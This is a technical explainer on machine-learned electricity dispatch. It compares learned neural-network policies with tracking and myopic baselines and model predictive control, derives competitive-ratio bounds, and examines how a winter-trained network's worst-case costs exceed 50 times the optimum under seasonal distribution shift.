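# Machine-learned dispatch of wind and solar power: average gains and worst-case failures under distribution shift

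## What does a dispatcher decide when wind and solar output varies?

Electricity dispatch means setting how much each controllable power plant produces in each period of the day so that supply matches demand. Grid operators, the organisations that run regional power systems, do this with software that solves an optimisation problem every few minutes. Wind and solar output varies with the weather, so controllable plants (mostly gas, coal and hydropower, and now large batteries) have to supply the rest. Researchers have therefore trained machine-learning models on past weather and demand, either to forecast upcoming conditions or to choose plant outputs directly. These models work quickly and often lower the average cost. However, they can do much worse than a simple cautious rule on days unlike their training data, when operators must still match supply to demand.

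### Net demand over one day

A dispatcher works with net demand, which is electricity demand minus wind and solar output. The table shows an invented day on a small grid, in megawatts (MW).

| Hours | Demand | Wind | Solar | Net demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–04:00 | 600 | 150 | 0 | 450 |
| 04:00–08:00 | 700 | 150 | 50 | 500 |
| 08:00–12:00 | 800 | 100 | 350 | 350 |
| 12:00–16:00 | 850 | 50 | 500 | 300 |
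| 16:00–20:00 | 950 | 50 | 100 | 800 |
| 20:00–24:00 | 800 | 100 | 0 | 700 |

From early afternoon to evening, demand rises by 100 MW and solar output falls by 400 MW as the sun goes down, so net demand rises by 500 MW.

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which serves about 80% of the state's demand, uses the same definition but calls the quantity "net load". According to CAISO's *Final 2027 Flexible Capacity Needs Assessment and Final 2027 Availability Assessment Hours* (2026), the largest three-hour rise in net load in 2025 was 24,896 MW, in March, and the operator expects a rise of about 29,228 MW in March 2027. CAISO's *Key Statistics* (2026) put the highest total demand of July 2026 at 43,625 MW. On a spring evening, controllable plants may therefore have to increase their output by more than half of that July peak within three hours.

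### From the day before to the next five minutes

Some plants need hours of notice and others need minutes, so operators decide in stages, starting the day before. CAISO's *Products and services* describes a day-ahead market in which the operator collects bids, uses a model of the whole transmission network to look for the cheapest generation that can serve forecast demand, and publishes the results at 1:00 p.m. ISO Newswire's *Who decides where New England’s electricity comes from?* (2026) explains that ISO New England runs its day-ahead market in one-hour steps and its real-time market in five-minute steps.

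Day-ahead work includes unit commitment, the choice of which plants to switch on, which is separate from deciding how much each will produce. A large thermal plant usually has to run for a minimum time once started and stay off for a minimum time once stopped. In California, the operator runs an extra pass after the main market to designate additional plants that must be ready the next day. Training slides from ISO-NE (2024) describe real-time dispatch as using the cheapest of the committed plants. A slow-starting plant that was not committed the day before therefore cannot help meet demand that evening, however cheap its power.

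Operators also hold back reserve, capacity kept free to cover forecast errors and failures. In CAISO, spinning reserve comes from units already connected to the grid, and non-spinning reserve comes from units that can connect and reach a specified output. Both must respond within ten minutes. CAISO also uses regulation, which follows automatic signals to keep the grid's frequency close to 60 hertz. The amount of reserve needed depends largely on which failures are possible. ISO New England's operators simulate the loss of each system component every few minutes, according to ISO-NE's *What We Do*. California's capacity requirement for each month is the largest expected three-hour rise in net demand plus an allowance for the worst single failure or 3.5% of peak demand, whichever is larger. The requirement for March 2027 is 30,378 MW.

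On 6 December 2025, at 16:43, the grid operator ERCOT (the Electric Reliability Council of Texas) found that its spare running capacity, excluding what it had already set aside as reserve, would not cover the net demand forecast for half an hour later. Wind and solar were producing less than forecast. ERCOT called on 1,415 MW of reserve from offline plants and used it for an hour and 31 minutes, as Mereness (2025) told its board in *Item 10*. The grid ran reliably throughout. Operators hold reserve to cover ordinary forecast errors like this one.

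In the last stage, dispatch itself, the dispatcher sets the output of each running plant for the next few minutes. California does this every 15 and every 5 minutes. Since 5 December 2025, ERCOT has chosen energy and reserve together every five minutes; before that, its real-time market treated the previous day's reserve assignments as fixed. The software now calculates whether each megawatt is worth more as energy or as reserve, according to the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG, 2026). ERCOT's *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B)* (2025) cites an estimated saving of $2.5 to $6.4 billion a year in energy costs. This saving comes from better optimisation without a learned policy, and it suggests how much money depends on these routine decisions.

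### Why ramping costs money, and why a shortage costs more than a surplus

A dispatcher can't simply follow net demand up and down, because changing a plant's output costs money. Christianson, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust machine-learned algorithms for efficient grid operation* that conventional fossil-fuel plants burn fuel less efficiently and need more maintenance when they ramp and cycle often. The dispatcher's choice in one period therefore affects costs in the next. A choice that looks cheap at 16:00 can leave a plant at the wrong level for 17:00, and moving it again costs more money.

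Scheduling too much or too little power for net demand also costs money, but a shortage is much worse than a surplus. When there is too much power, the operator can usually turn down some wind and solar farms, losing only cheap electricity. California discarded 241,073 megawatt-hours (MWh) of wind and solar output this way in July 2026. When there is too little power and the reserve has run out, the operator has to cut customers off, which is known as load shedding.

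Australia's market rules put rough prices on shortage and surplus. The Australian Energy Market Commission capped the wholesale price at 23,200 Australian dollars per MWh from July 2026, and the price goes to that cap during load shedding. In a surplus, the price can fall to a floor of minus 1,000 dollars. The 23-to-1 ratio is only indicative, because market limits don't measure harm. A more direct measure is the value of lost load, the cost assigned to each unit of demand that goes unserved. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) surveyed Texas customers and estimated $35,685 per MWh for a one-hour, system-wide outage. The American Public Power Association reported that state commissioners then adopted $35,000.

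A surplus can also become an emergency if demand on the grid falls so low that the operator has to intervene. Shortages are expensive, but there is a limit to what is worth paying to prevent them. In AEMC's *2026 Reliability Standard and Settings Review* (2026), the Reliability Panel recommended a slightly looser standard from July 2028, equivalent to an average of 16 minutes of unserved energy a year instead of 10, because new gas plants had become more expensive to build and the estimated value that customers place on reliability had fallen.

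### The simplified problem

Much of the research on learned dispatch strips all this down to a single controllable output and two costs. Li, Yang and Ren, in *Robustified Learning for Online Optimization with Memory Costs*, a 2023 conference paper, use the following version. Choose outputs x_1, x_2, … x_T to minimise the sum, over all periods t, of

α|x_t − y_t| + |x_t − x_(t−1)|

where y_t is net demand in period t. The first term is the operating cost of a mismatch, which more expensive sources or storage have to cover. The second is the ramping cost. The number α sets how much a mismatch matters relative to a change in output. The dispatcher learns y_t only when period t begins, must then fix x_t, and cannot go back and revise it.

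Li and colleagues set α to 0.2 and use hourly periods, so one megawatt of mismatch costs 0.2 for each hour it lasts, and one megawatt of change costs 1. Ramping to a new level therefore lowers the total cost only if that level is needed for more than five hours, or more than ten if the dispatcher later ramps back.

On the day in the table, with the plant starting at 450 MW, following net demand exactly costs 850, all of it for ramping. Staying at 450 MW until 16:00, then stepping up to 700 MW and remaining there, costs 250 for ramping and 320 for mismatches, 570 in total. No other schedule is cheaper. This is the offline optimum, the cheapest dispatch a person could choose if they knew the whole day in advance. No real dispatcher can count on achieving it, but researchers use it as a benchmark because they can compute it afterwards with an ordinary solver.

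In this example, the right decision at 16:00 depends on what net demand will be at 20:00, which the dispatcher can't tell from the current reading. Net demand jumps to 800 MW at 16:00. If it will stay high until midnight, stepping up to 700 MW is right. If it will fall back to 450 MW at 20:00, the cheapest choice is not to move, because four hours of avoided mismatch save 0.8 per megawatt and the move costs at least 1.

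### What the simplified problem leaves out

The formula penalizes a megawatt of surplus and a megawatt of shortage equally. In the example, the offline optimum leaves the grid 150 MW over at midday and 100 MW short for four hours in the evening. On a real grid, reserve would probably cover the evening shortage at moderate cost. With no reserve left, 400 MWh would go unserved, a loss of $14 million at the Texas value. Li and colleagues also set net demand to zero whenever wind and solar exceed demand, which excludes that kind of surplus from the problem.

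The simplified formula also leaves out several physical constraints. Power lines can carry only so much, so a cheap plant in the wrong place may be useless. Ferris (2026), in *Markets and Pricing*, sets out a fuller dispatch model in which supply and demand must balance at every node of the network, with further constraints for unit commitment, reserves and equipment failures. Without these constraints, the simplified formula does not account for plants switching on or off, or for failures such as the two generating units that tripped in Texas during the 48 hours of operation that Mereness described to ERCOT's board.

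Most controllable plants have ramp limits, which restrict how fast they can change output and are separate from ramping costs. Under the formula, a plant can raise output by 500 MW in one step as long as it pays the ramping cost. With a ramp limit, it may be unable to do so at any price, and the dispatcher has to start raising output before net demand rises. The dispatcher then needs to look ahead to avoid blackouts as well as to save money.

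Christianson and colleagues include some of the missing detail, though they model a single plant rather than a grid. The plant has three gas turbines and one steam turbine, with limits on each turbine's output and fuel costs that vary with the weather. The turbines must together meet net demand for electricity and demand for steam. In the paper's formula, α multiplies the ramping term rather than the mismatch, so its values can't be compared with those of Li and colleagues.

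The omissions make the simplified problem unreliable for estimating dollar costs or blackout risk. They matter much less for its main use, which is to compare how well different rules perform when the future is unknown.

### A forecast or a policy

Machine learning can enter this problem in two quite different places.

One use of machine learning is to predict demand, wind or solar output for the coming hours. A conventional optimiser then uses the prediction to choose the dispatch. Xu, Chu and Teng (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Power System Operations*, note that such a forecast usually just supplies numbers for the optimisation problem, whose structure can stay the same. The optimiser still enforces the limits on lines and plants, but if the forecast is bad, its plan will suit the predicted conditions rather than the actual ones.

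The other is a learned policy, a model that maps what is known now directly to a dispatch decision. The one in Li and colleagues is a small neural network with two hidden layers of eight neurons each. It takes the previous output and the current net demand, returns the next output, and is trained to lower the total cost over many past days. It never predicts net demand at 20:00, but its weights implicitly contain a forecast. If high net demand at 16:00 usually lasted until midnight in the training data, a network that raises output at 16:00 will have had lower costs in training.

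The two can also overlap. Christianson and colleagues train a network that takes explicit forecasts and outputs the dispatch. It replaces model predictive control, which solves an optimisation over the next few forecast periods, applies only the first decision, then repeats. Several US operators already use model predictive control in their real-time markets. The network runs about a thousand times faster. Its final layer ensures that every dispatch respects the capacity limits and balances supply and demand, but doesn't guarantee a low-cost dispatch.

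The distinction matters most under distribution shift, when the data a model receives in use differ statistically from its training data, as winter weather differs from summer weather. Either kind of model can then go wrong. With a separate forecast, the operator can compare predicted net demand with actual net demand and may notice the error within the hour. A policy like the one Li and colleagues trained gives the operator only an output level, with no prediction to check, and whether that level was a good choice may depend on hours that have not happened yet.

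## How do a learned policy and a conservative baseline choose an output?

Suppose a plant is producing 100 MW when net demand rises to 110 MW. The dispatcher has to choose an output without knowing whether the rise will last an hour or all day. As before, a megawatt of mismatch costs α = 0.2 an hour and a megawatt of ramping costs 1. Researchers compare four rules for making this choice: the tracking baseline, the myopic baseline, model predictive control and a neural network trained on past days.

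### Two rules without a forecast

The tracking baseline minimises the current period's operating cost and ignores ramping. In the simplified problem, mismatch is the only operating cost, so the rule sets output x_t equal to net demand y_t every hour. Here it moves the plant to 110 MW at once, for a ramping cost of 10. If net demand drops back an hour later, the plant follows it down for another 10. Christianson and colleagues point out that this rule resembles the single-stage dispatch that power system operators widely use. The rule is conservative in that it never leaves a mismatch, but it ramps more than any sensible alternative.

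The myopic baseline minimises the current period's operating cost plus its ramping cost. It picks the x that minimises

α|x − y_t| + |x − x_(t−1)|

Moving the plant d megawatts towards net demand lowers the mismatch cost by αd and adds a ramping cost of d. If α is below 1, the ramping cost exceeds the saving for every d, so the plant does not move. The same is true every hour, so the plant stays at its starting output all day, however net demand changes. At α = 0.2, the savings from a move would equal its ramping cost after five hours, but the rule counts only one hour of savings. If α is above 1, the saving exceeds the ramping cost, so the plant moves all the way to net demand and the rule is identical to the tracking baseline.

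Li and colleagues call the tracking baseline "Robust" and the myopic baseline "Greedy". Christianson and colleagues call the tracking baseline "Greedy" and also describe it as myopic. A claim that the network beats "Greedy" therefore refers to a different rule in each paper.

### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) adds forecasts. At the start of period t it takes the current net demand y_t and forecasts ŷ_(t+1), … ŷ_(t+w) for the next w periods. It then finds the planned outputs z_0, z_1, … z_w that minimise

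α|z_0 − y_t| + |z_0 − x_(t−1)| + Σ (α|z_k − ŷ_(t+k)| + |z_k − z_(k−1)|), summed over k = 1 to w

Only z_0 takes effect before the controller solves the problem again in the next period.

This adapts the objective in *Robustifying machine-learned algorithms for efficient grid operation* by Christianson, Yeh and colleagues, the 2022 workshop version of the cogeneration study. The 2025 paper prints the objective without the term for ramping from the previous output. Read literally, that version would ignore the cost of the plant's next change in output.

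With w = 0, MPC is the myopic baseline. A short lookahead doesn't help much either. Since a move needs five hours to pay for itself, MPC never moves if the window covers fewer than that, including the current hour. With six hours in the window and accurate forecasts, it chooses correctly in both versions of the example:

| Rule | Total cost if the rise lasts 1 hour | Total cost if the rise lasts 24 hours |
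|---|---|---|
| Tracking baseline | 20 | 10 |
| Myopic baseline | 2 | 48 |
| MPC, six-hour window, accurate forecasts | 2 | 10 |
| Offline optimum | 2 | 10 |

Inaccurate forecasts can cause MPC to repeat either baseline's loss. If the forecast wrongly predicts that a one-hour rise will last, MPC ramps up and then back down, which costs 20. If the forecast wrongly predicts every hour that net demand is about to fall, the plant stays at 100 MW and the day costs 48. Persistent errors like these are realistic. Chen, Agarwal and colleagues (2015), in *Online Convex Optimization Using Predictions*, note that an overestimate in one period is likely to be followed by another.

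### A network trained on total cost

Li and colleagues' learned policy has the form

x_t = h(x_(t−1), y_t)

where h is a small neural network. Engineers call such a network recurrent because each output becomes an input in the next period.

A program trains the network offline, before anyone uses it. The program runs the network through a past day, hour by hour, and adds up the mismatch and ramping costs. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that total, including the effects on later hours, and adjusts the weights to lower it. It repeats this over many past days. Training took Li and colleagues about three minutes on a 2020 laptop.

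The trained weights depend on how long rises lasted in the training data. Suppose a rise from 100 to 110 MW lasted one hour in nine out of ten past cases and all day in the tenth. Holding still would have cost 6.6 on average and tracking 19. If the proportions were reversed, holding still would have cost 43.4 on average and tracking 11. Training pushes the network towards the response that would have had the lowest average cost in the past, which may be a partial move. The responses of the two baselines don't depend on past data.

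Christianson and colleagues' network also takes forecasts as inputs. In the 2025 study, they trained it to minimise the average of MPC's lookahead objective over 100 days of data. In the 2022 version, they trained a network to copy the decisions MPC had made on 200 days, and its cost on the test days was only 0.55% higher than MPC's.

### What the competitive ratio promises

The competitive ratio of a rule is the largest value, over all possible inputs, of the rule's total cost divided by the offline optimum's, when both start from the same output. A ratio of 3 means that the rule's cost is at most three times the optimum's for any sequence of net demand. The ratio does not depend on how likely each sequence is.

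The bound for the tracking baseline is max(2/α, 1). *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) proves it using the triangle inequality, the fact that a direct route is never longer than a detour. The proof is short in the simplified problem.

Let u_t be the offline optimum's output in period t. Over the day, let M be the sum of its mismatches |u_t − y_t| and R the sum of its output changes |u_t − u_(t−1)|. The optimum's total cost is then αM + R.

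The tracking baseline has no mismatch, so it pays only for moving from y_(t−1) to y_t in each period, counting the starting output as y_0. A detour through the optimum's two outputs is at least as long as the direct move:

|y_t − y_(t−1)| ≤ |y_t − u_t| + |u_t − u_(t−1)| + |u_(t−1) − y_(t−1)|

Add this up over the day. The middle terms sum to R. Each of the optimum's mismatches appears at most twice, once for its own period and once for the next, so the other terms sum to at most 2M. The tracking baseline therefore costs at most

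2M + R = (2/α)·αM + R ≤ max(2/α, 1)·(αM + R)

which is the bound.

At α = 0.2 the bound is 10. The one-hour rise in the table reaches it, with a cost of 20 against 2, so no better proof could lower it. The general theorem covers many outputs at once and any operating cost that rises by at least α for each unit of distance from its minimum. Its bound is lower than two earlier bounds, which were 1 + 2/α (11 here) from a 2020 analysis of the same rule by Lin and colleagues, and 3 + 8/α (43 here) for a more elaborate algorithm called online balanced descent.

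### The myopic baseline over a single day

Li and colleagues chose the tracking baseline as their safe rule because the myopic baseline has no provably bounded competitive ratio. That is true if the number of periods can grow without limit, but a similar argument bounds the ratio when the number of periods, T, is fixed.

With α below 1 the plant stays at its starting output x_0, so the rule costs α times the sum of |y_t − x_0|. In any period,

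|y_t − x_0| ≤ |y_t − u_t| + |u_t − x_0| ≤ |y_t − u_t| + R

because the optimum can't be further from the starting output than the total distance it has moved. Adding up over T periods and multiplying by α gives a cost of at most

αM + αT·R ≤ max(1, αT)·(αM + R)

so the competitive ratio is at most max(1, αT).

The day-long rise in the table also reaches this bound. With T = 24, αT is 4.8, and holding still costs 48 against 10. Over a single day at these prices, the myopic baseline's guaranteed cost ratio is therefore less than half the tracking baseline's 10. The tracking baseline has the better guarantee only when T exceeds 2/α², which is 50 hours here. In Li and colleagues' September–December test, the largest cost ratios were 4.8 for the myopic baseline and 5.0 for the tracking baseline.

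The length of a period also matters. If mismatch still costs 0.2 an hour but the dispatcher decides every 15 minutes, α falls to 0.05 and T rises to 96. The myopic bound stays at 4.8, but the tracking bound rises to 40 because a spike may now last only 15 minutes and the rule would still follow it.

The myopic baseline is still not a safe way to run a grid. In the day-long rise, it leaves the plant 10 MW short for 24 hours, so reserve or some other source would have to supply the missing 240 MWh.

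In *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning*, an extended version of the 2021 paper, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) show that no fixed weight on ramping solves the problem. If the weight is below α, the rule behaves exactly like the tracking baseline. If it is above α, the plant can keep the same output indefinitely while mismatch costs build up, and the ratio grows without bound as T increases.

More sophisticated rules can do better when there is only one output. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Bansal and colleagues that achieves a ratio of 2 on the real line, and a later proof that no rule can improve on it. Li and colleagues compared a network with two very simple rules and did not include a rule with this guarantee, the best available for a single plant.

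With perfect forecasts, MPC can get even closer to the optimum. Chen and colleagues give a ratio of 1 + O(1/w) for one output, so the excess over the optimum shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the lookahead w. The guarantee doesn't extend to several outputs, and real forecasts are not perfect.

### Why a trained network has no such bound

The two proofs work because, for every possible input, the tracking baseline has no mismatch and the myopic baseline never moves. Nobody knows of a comparable fact about h. Training lowers the network's average cost over the training days but doesn't limit what it does on other inputs.

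A day of constant net demand can violate any bound that limits the network's cost to a finite multiple of the optimal or baseline cost. Suppose the plant starts at 100 MW and net demand stays at 100 MW for 24 hours. The offline optimum and both baselines have zero cost. If the network's output drifts to 101 MW, its cost is positive and therefore exceeds any finite multiple of theirs.

A drift of one megawatt adds little cost. The large losses come from inputs far outside the training data. If a network was trained on days when net demand ranged from 50 to 150 MW, its output might level off at 150 MW for any higher demand. On a day that starts and stays at 300 MW, it would ramp down by 150 MW and then be 150 MW short for 24 hours. This would cost 870, while holding output at 300 MW would cost nothing.

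According to Li and colleagues, a network's ratio can become arbitrarily bad because of distribution shift, hard or adversarial inputs, or a model too small to represent a good rule. Rutten, Christianson and colleagues (2022) add in *Smoothed Online Optimization with Unreliable Predictions* that such models provide no measure of their uncertainty, so a dispatcher can't tell whether the training data included a thousand similar days or none.

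Christianson and colleagues restrict the network to feasible outputs with a formula called a gauge map in its last layer. This doesn't supply a bound either, because many feasible dispatches are bad, and a sequence of individually reasonable dispatches can be worse.

If two identical plants must together supply a steady 200 MW, a network that alternates between 150 + 50 and 50 + 150 meets demand exactly in every period. But it also ramps each plant by 100 MW between periods, while the offline optimum doesn't ramp at all after the first period. The gauge map would accept all of these dispatches because it checks each period separately, and ramping cost depends on the change in output from one period to the next. Researchers have obtained cost bounds by adding a second rule that limits how much worse than a baseline the network's decisions can be.

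### Why use a network at all?

Christianson and colleagues timed how long three methods took on a cloud computer to produce a day's dispatch for the cogeneration plant, with one decision every 15 minutes. MPC looking six periods ahead took about 45 minutes, the tracking baseline about 30 seconds, and the network under two seconds.

The tracking baseline takes longer here than in the simplified problem because it has to divide the load among four turbines. Like MPC, it searches for the cheapest solution each time. The network only runs its inputs through a fixed series of calculations.

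Still, 45 minutes for 96 decisions is about 28 seconds each, so MPC is already fast enough to schedule this one plant every 15 minutes with forecasts reaching 90 minutes ahead. Speed becomes a constraint on larger problems, because the plant's fuel costs are nonconvex, and for such costs MPC's computing time grows exponentially with the lookahead. Nonconvex means roughly that a search can get stuck at a solution that is only the best nearby. In the 2022 version, which had two generators, a lookahead of 12 periods and a different solver, MPC needed more than eight hours for a day's decisions, or about five minutes each, while the network took less than a second. The size of the speed advantage therefore depends heavily on the solver and the lookahead.

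Training may use up some of the saved time. The 2022 network learned from MPC's own decisions on 200 days. At eight hours of computing for each day, producing those examples would take about 1,600 hours. The 2025 method avoids this by training the network directly on the lookahead objective, without solving the lookahead problem.

Speed could matter more on a whole grid. Baker, Kay and colleagues (2025) say in *AI-driven Grid Optimization Can Reduce Emissions* that most US grids run on a linear approximation of the power flow equations. The resulting dispatch isn't physically feasible, so operators adjust it afterwards and lose some efficiency. The paper proposes using machine learning to bypass the optimisation, with the full equations as the target.

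Speed hardly matters in Li and colleagues' problem, because with one output and convex costs, an ordinary solver can handle a lookahead of several hours almost instantly. The argument for using a neural network is that rules with worst-case guarantees can be expensive on ordinary days, and a network fitted to such days should cost less on average, provided that the days it is used on resemble its training data.

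## What happened when a policy trained in winter was tested in other seasons?

An early experiment by Li and colleagues shows that a learned policy can do well on average but very badly on particular days. They trained their network on weather from January and February 2015, then used it unchanged for the other ten months. In March and April, it beat the tracking baseline both on average and in the worst case. From September to December, its average cost was still lower than the baseline's, but its worst-case cost was more than 50 times the offline optimum. From May to August, it did worse than the baseline on both measures.

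### Turning weather records into net demand

The experiment did not use measurements from real wind or solar farms. Li and colleagues took hourly wind speed, sunlight and temperature from the National Solar Radiation Database and calculated what an imaginary set of turbines and panels would have produced. Their formula for wind output, in watts, is

½ × 0.30 × 1.23 × 500,000 × V³

where V is the wind speed in metres per second. The other numbers are the share of the wind's energy that the turbines convert, the density of air in kilograms per cubic metre, and the area in square metres that the blades sweep. The formula for solar output is

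½ × 0.10 × 10,000 × I × (1 − 0.05 × (C − 25))

where I is sunlight in watts per square metre, C is the temperature in degrees Celsius, 0.10 is the panels' efficiency and 10,000 is their area in square metres.

With these values, nearly all the variation in renewable output comes from the wind. Wind at 5 metres per second yields about 11.5 MW and at 10 metres per second about 92 MW, while full sun at 25 °C yields only 0.5 MW. Summer's longer days therefore barely affect net demand. The seasons differ mainly in wind, and perhaps in electricity demand. Li and colleagues don't say where their demand figures come from or which site the weather data describe.

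The wind formula also has no upper limit. Doubling the wind speed always multiplies output by eight, whereas real turbines reach their maximum output at roughly 12 to 15 metres per second and shut down in storms. Calculated output therefore swings more sharply in strong wind than a real wind farm's would. The solar formula cuts output by 5% for each degree above 25 °C, about ten times the loss in real panels, but solar output is too small here for that to matter much.

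### Training and test cases

Each case is a run of 25 consecutive hours. The first hour sets the plant's starting output, and the dispatcher then makes 24 hourly decisions at α = 0.2. Li and colleagues moved this window forward one hour at a time, so 1,440 hours of winter data gave them 1,416 training cases. Neighbouring cases share 24 of their 25 hours, so the full set covers only about 60 separate days of weather.

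The test cases were built the same way. September to December contains about 2,900 such windows, and a single unusual hour can appear in as many as 25 of them. Every case starts from the first hour's level, so a bad decision at the end of one day never leaves the plant at the wrong level for the next.

The network has two hidden layers of eight neurons and only about a hundred adjustable weights. It receives no information about the hour, the month or the forecast. The training program went through the winter cases 140 times.

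Li and colleagues mention the option of retraining the network as each month's data came in, but they kept the weights fixed to show the value of a correction method that limits the network's losses relative to the tracking baseline. The experiment is therefore a deliberately hard test of the uncorrected network.

### Results by season

Each cell below gives the normalised average cost, then the largest cost ratio in the test. Li and colleagues describe some of the comparisons only in words.

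| Test months | Learned policy | Tracking baseline | Myopic baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April | Better than tracking on both | Worse than the learned policy on both | No result given |
| May–August | 1.367; 11.167 | Better than the learned policy on both | Worse than tracking |
| September–December | 1.45; above 50 | 1.534; 5.0 | 1.503; 4.8 |

From September to December, the network's total cost was 45% above the offline optimum's, compared with 53% for the tracking baseline, a saving of about 5.5%.

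In these months, the myopic baseline, which never moves the plant at α = 0.2, beat the tracking baseline on both measures. The network saved only about 3.5% relative to the myopic baseline, so more than a third of its saving over the tracking baseline was available from never moving the plant. A grid operator deciding whether to adopt the network would want to compare it with the best simple rule.

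The network's worst-case cost ratio was more than ten times either baseline's. It did not fit on the chart that compares the methods, and Li and colleagues give it only as "50+". Their plot of how often each ratio occurred shows that the network had low ratios in more cases than the tracking baseline did, but also a long tail of high ones. The plot stops at a ratio of 4, and they don't say how many cases lie beyond it.

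That count matters because a ratio above 50 might have occurred in one case, in two dozen overlapping cases that all contain the same storm, or on many unrelated days. There is some indirect evidence that the bad cases raised the average cost, since the corrected network had a lower average cost than the plain one. Li and colleagues attribute this to the tracking baseline's guidance in cases that the network handled badly. But they also trained the corrected network differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cost of those cases.

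### Why did the network lose in summer?

Li and colleagues attribute the May–August result to weather that differed greatly from the winter training data. That explanation doesn't fully fit the results, because the network did better relative to the offline optimum in May–August than in September–December, both on average (1.367 against 1.45) and in the worst case (11.167 against more than 50).

The network lost to the tracking baseline in summer because the baseline improved even more than the network did. The baseline's normalised average cost was 1.534 in September–December and must have been below the network's 1.367 in May–August. Each season's costs are relative to that season's own optimum, so the network's lower cost in summer may reflect easier days rather than better decisions.

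Changes in net demand may have lasted longer in summer, which would make following net demand work better than holding still. That would also explain why the myopic baseline beat the tracking baseline in September–December and lost to it in May–August. A network trained on shorter winter fluctuations might then have moved the plant too little. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues did not measure how long changes lasted or how far each season's data differed from the training data.

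Changing the season makes the test data less like the training data, but it also makes the dispatch problem itself easier or harder, so the seasonal comparison mixes two effects. *Online Allocation with Replenishable Budgets* (2024) describes a cleaner test on a different problem, deciding how to use a limited budget over time. When the test cases came from the same distribution as the training cases, a trained network had the best worst-case ratio of the methods compared. When the researchers added random noise to 30% of the test cases, the network's average result and worst-case ratio both became worse than those of two conservative rules.

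The noise lowered the best achievable average result by less than 2%, but it reversed the ranking. This supports Li and colleagues' general claim that distribution shift can remove a network's advantage, even though their own seasonal figures can't show how much of the change came from shift.

### Which days gave the baselines their worst ratios?

The baselines' largest cost ratios in September–December, 5.0 and 4.8, may come from the parameters α = 0.2 and T = 24, since 1/α = 5.0 and αT = 4.8. Li and colleagues don't explain the ratios. The following calculation is not in their paper, but it uses their cost formula and assumes that the plant's starting output equals net demand in the first hour.

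| Net demand | Tracking cost | Myopic cost | Optimal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW in the starting hour, then 0 for 24 hours | 100 | 480 | 100 |
| 0 in the starting hour and the next 23, then 100 MW in the last | 100 | 20 | 20 |

The first day reverses the earlier example of a day-long rise. The myopic baseline leaves the plant running at 100 MW when no one needs its output, and the baseline's ratio is again 4.8. The proof of the baseline's bound implies that this ratio can reach αT only when net demand changes in the first decision period and then stays constant, as it does on this day.

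On the second day, the tracking baseline ramps up by 100 MW in the final hour. The optimum leaves the plant at zero, and the resulting hour of mismatch costs 20. The tracking baseline's ratio is therefore 5, half its theoretical maximum.

Net demand should rarely be perfectly flat in data that depend on the cube of the wind speed. The most likely cause of the flat stretches is the rule that sets net demand to zero whenever wind and solar exceed demand. Under this rule, net demand can stay at exactly zero during a long windy spell, even though the wind keeps changing.

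Suppose such a spell lasts 24 hours. The window that starts one hour before it matches the first day in the table, except that net demand in that hour may not be 100 MW. The window that ends one hour after it matches the second day, with the same exception. A single windy spell could therefore have produced both baselines' worst ratios, and neither ratio depends on whether net demand changed by 1 MW or 100 MW.

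Both ratios also depend on where the window begins and ends. The tracking baseline's last-hour ramp looks wasteful because the window ends immediately afterwards. If the window continued for another 24 hours and net demand stayed at 100 MW, the optimum would ramp up too, and it would cost the same as the baseline. The myopic baseline's ratio on the first day would double to 9.6 if net demand stayed at zero for 48 hours.

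The zero rule may also have affected the network's result. If a windy spell lasts longer than 24 hours, some windows contain only zeros. The optimum costs nothing in those windows, so the network's ratio is infinite if the network produces any power. Li and colleagues don't describe how they treated such cases. In other windows the optimum's cost may be tiny but not zero, so a ratio above 50 can come from a small error on a very cheap day as well as from a large and costly error.

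### An earlier test with quadratic costs

In *Expert-Calibrated Learning for Online Optimization with Switching Costs*, Li, Yang and Ren (2022) had already run a similar test using weather from the same year and database. They used the same wind and solar formulas, but the controllable resource was a data centre on a small local grid. When wind and solar fell short, the data centre could use less electricity by switching off idle servers, postponing non-urgent work or letting its rooms get warmer.

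In each hour the controller chose a reduction x_t to match the remaining shortage y_t. The cost for the hour was

½(x_t − y_t)² + 5(x_t − x_(t−1))²

The cost grows with the square of each adjustment, so a good controller adjusts gradually. One adjustment of 10 MW costs 500, while ten adjustments of 1 MW cost 50 in total. In the linear version, both would cost 10.

The conservative baseline was also much better than the two in the 2023 experiment. This method, regularised online balanced descent, adds a penalty to the current hour's cost for being far from the current shortage. With the study's values, it moves 27% of the way from the previous output to the current shortage every hour, which is exactly the optimal step if the current shortage lasts forever. A rule that minimised only the current hour's cost would move only 9% of the way.

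This baseline's competitive ratio is ½(1 + √41), or about 3.7, and no rule can guarantee a lower one without knowing the future. The study therefore answers one objection to the later experiment, that the network looks good only because it is compared with crude alternatives.

Li and colleagues trained a network with three layers of ten neurons on data from January and February, which they expanded to 1,400 sequences of 24 hours. They tuned its settings on data from March and tested it on the remaining nine months. Each test day began with the last output of the previous day, so errors could carry over, as they would on a real system.

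The network had a lower average cost than the conservative baseline but a high worst-case ratio. The baseline's worst-case ratio was close to the theoretical minimum, and its average cost was very large because it didn't use past data. The later experiment showed the same trade-off from September to December. Together, the two results suggest that the trade-off doesn't depend on linear costs or a weak baseline.

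The worst losses may have fallen on very few days. Li and colleagues compared cost ratios above the 99th percentile, and the plain network trailed a corrected version by the most near the 100th. Nine months contain 275 days, so if each test case was a separate day, the top 1% is about three days.

As a rough check for distribution shift, the 2022 study by Li and colleagues compared January–March with the test months using t-SNE, a method that places similar sequences near each other on a flat map. The map shows that the two groups differ, but distances on a t-SNE map don't reliably measure how much. The study reports costs for all nine test months together, so its results can't be used to confirm the later finding that the network lost its average advantage in summer. It is also not an independent replication, because both studies used the same weather year and formulas and were done by the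 same researchers.

### How much depends on the set-up

One clear example is enough to show that a network can lower the average cost and still fail badly. Estimating how often this would happen in practice is harder, because much of the distribution shift came from the choice to train on two winter months. A grid operator usually has years of records and would train on several autumns. Some days would still be unlike any in the records, but probably far fewer.

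The data also cover only 2015, so it's impossible to tell whether the results are typical of each season or specific to that year. The ratio above 50 could reflect a regular feature of autumn wind or one freak event. Repeating the test on other years would show which.

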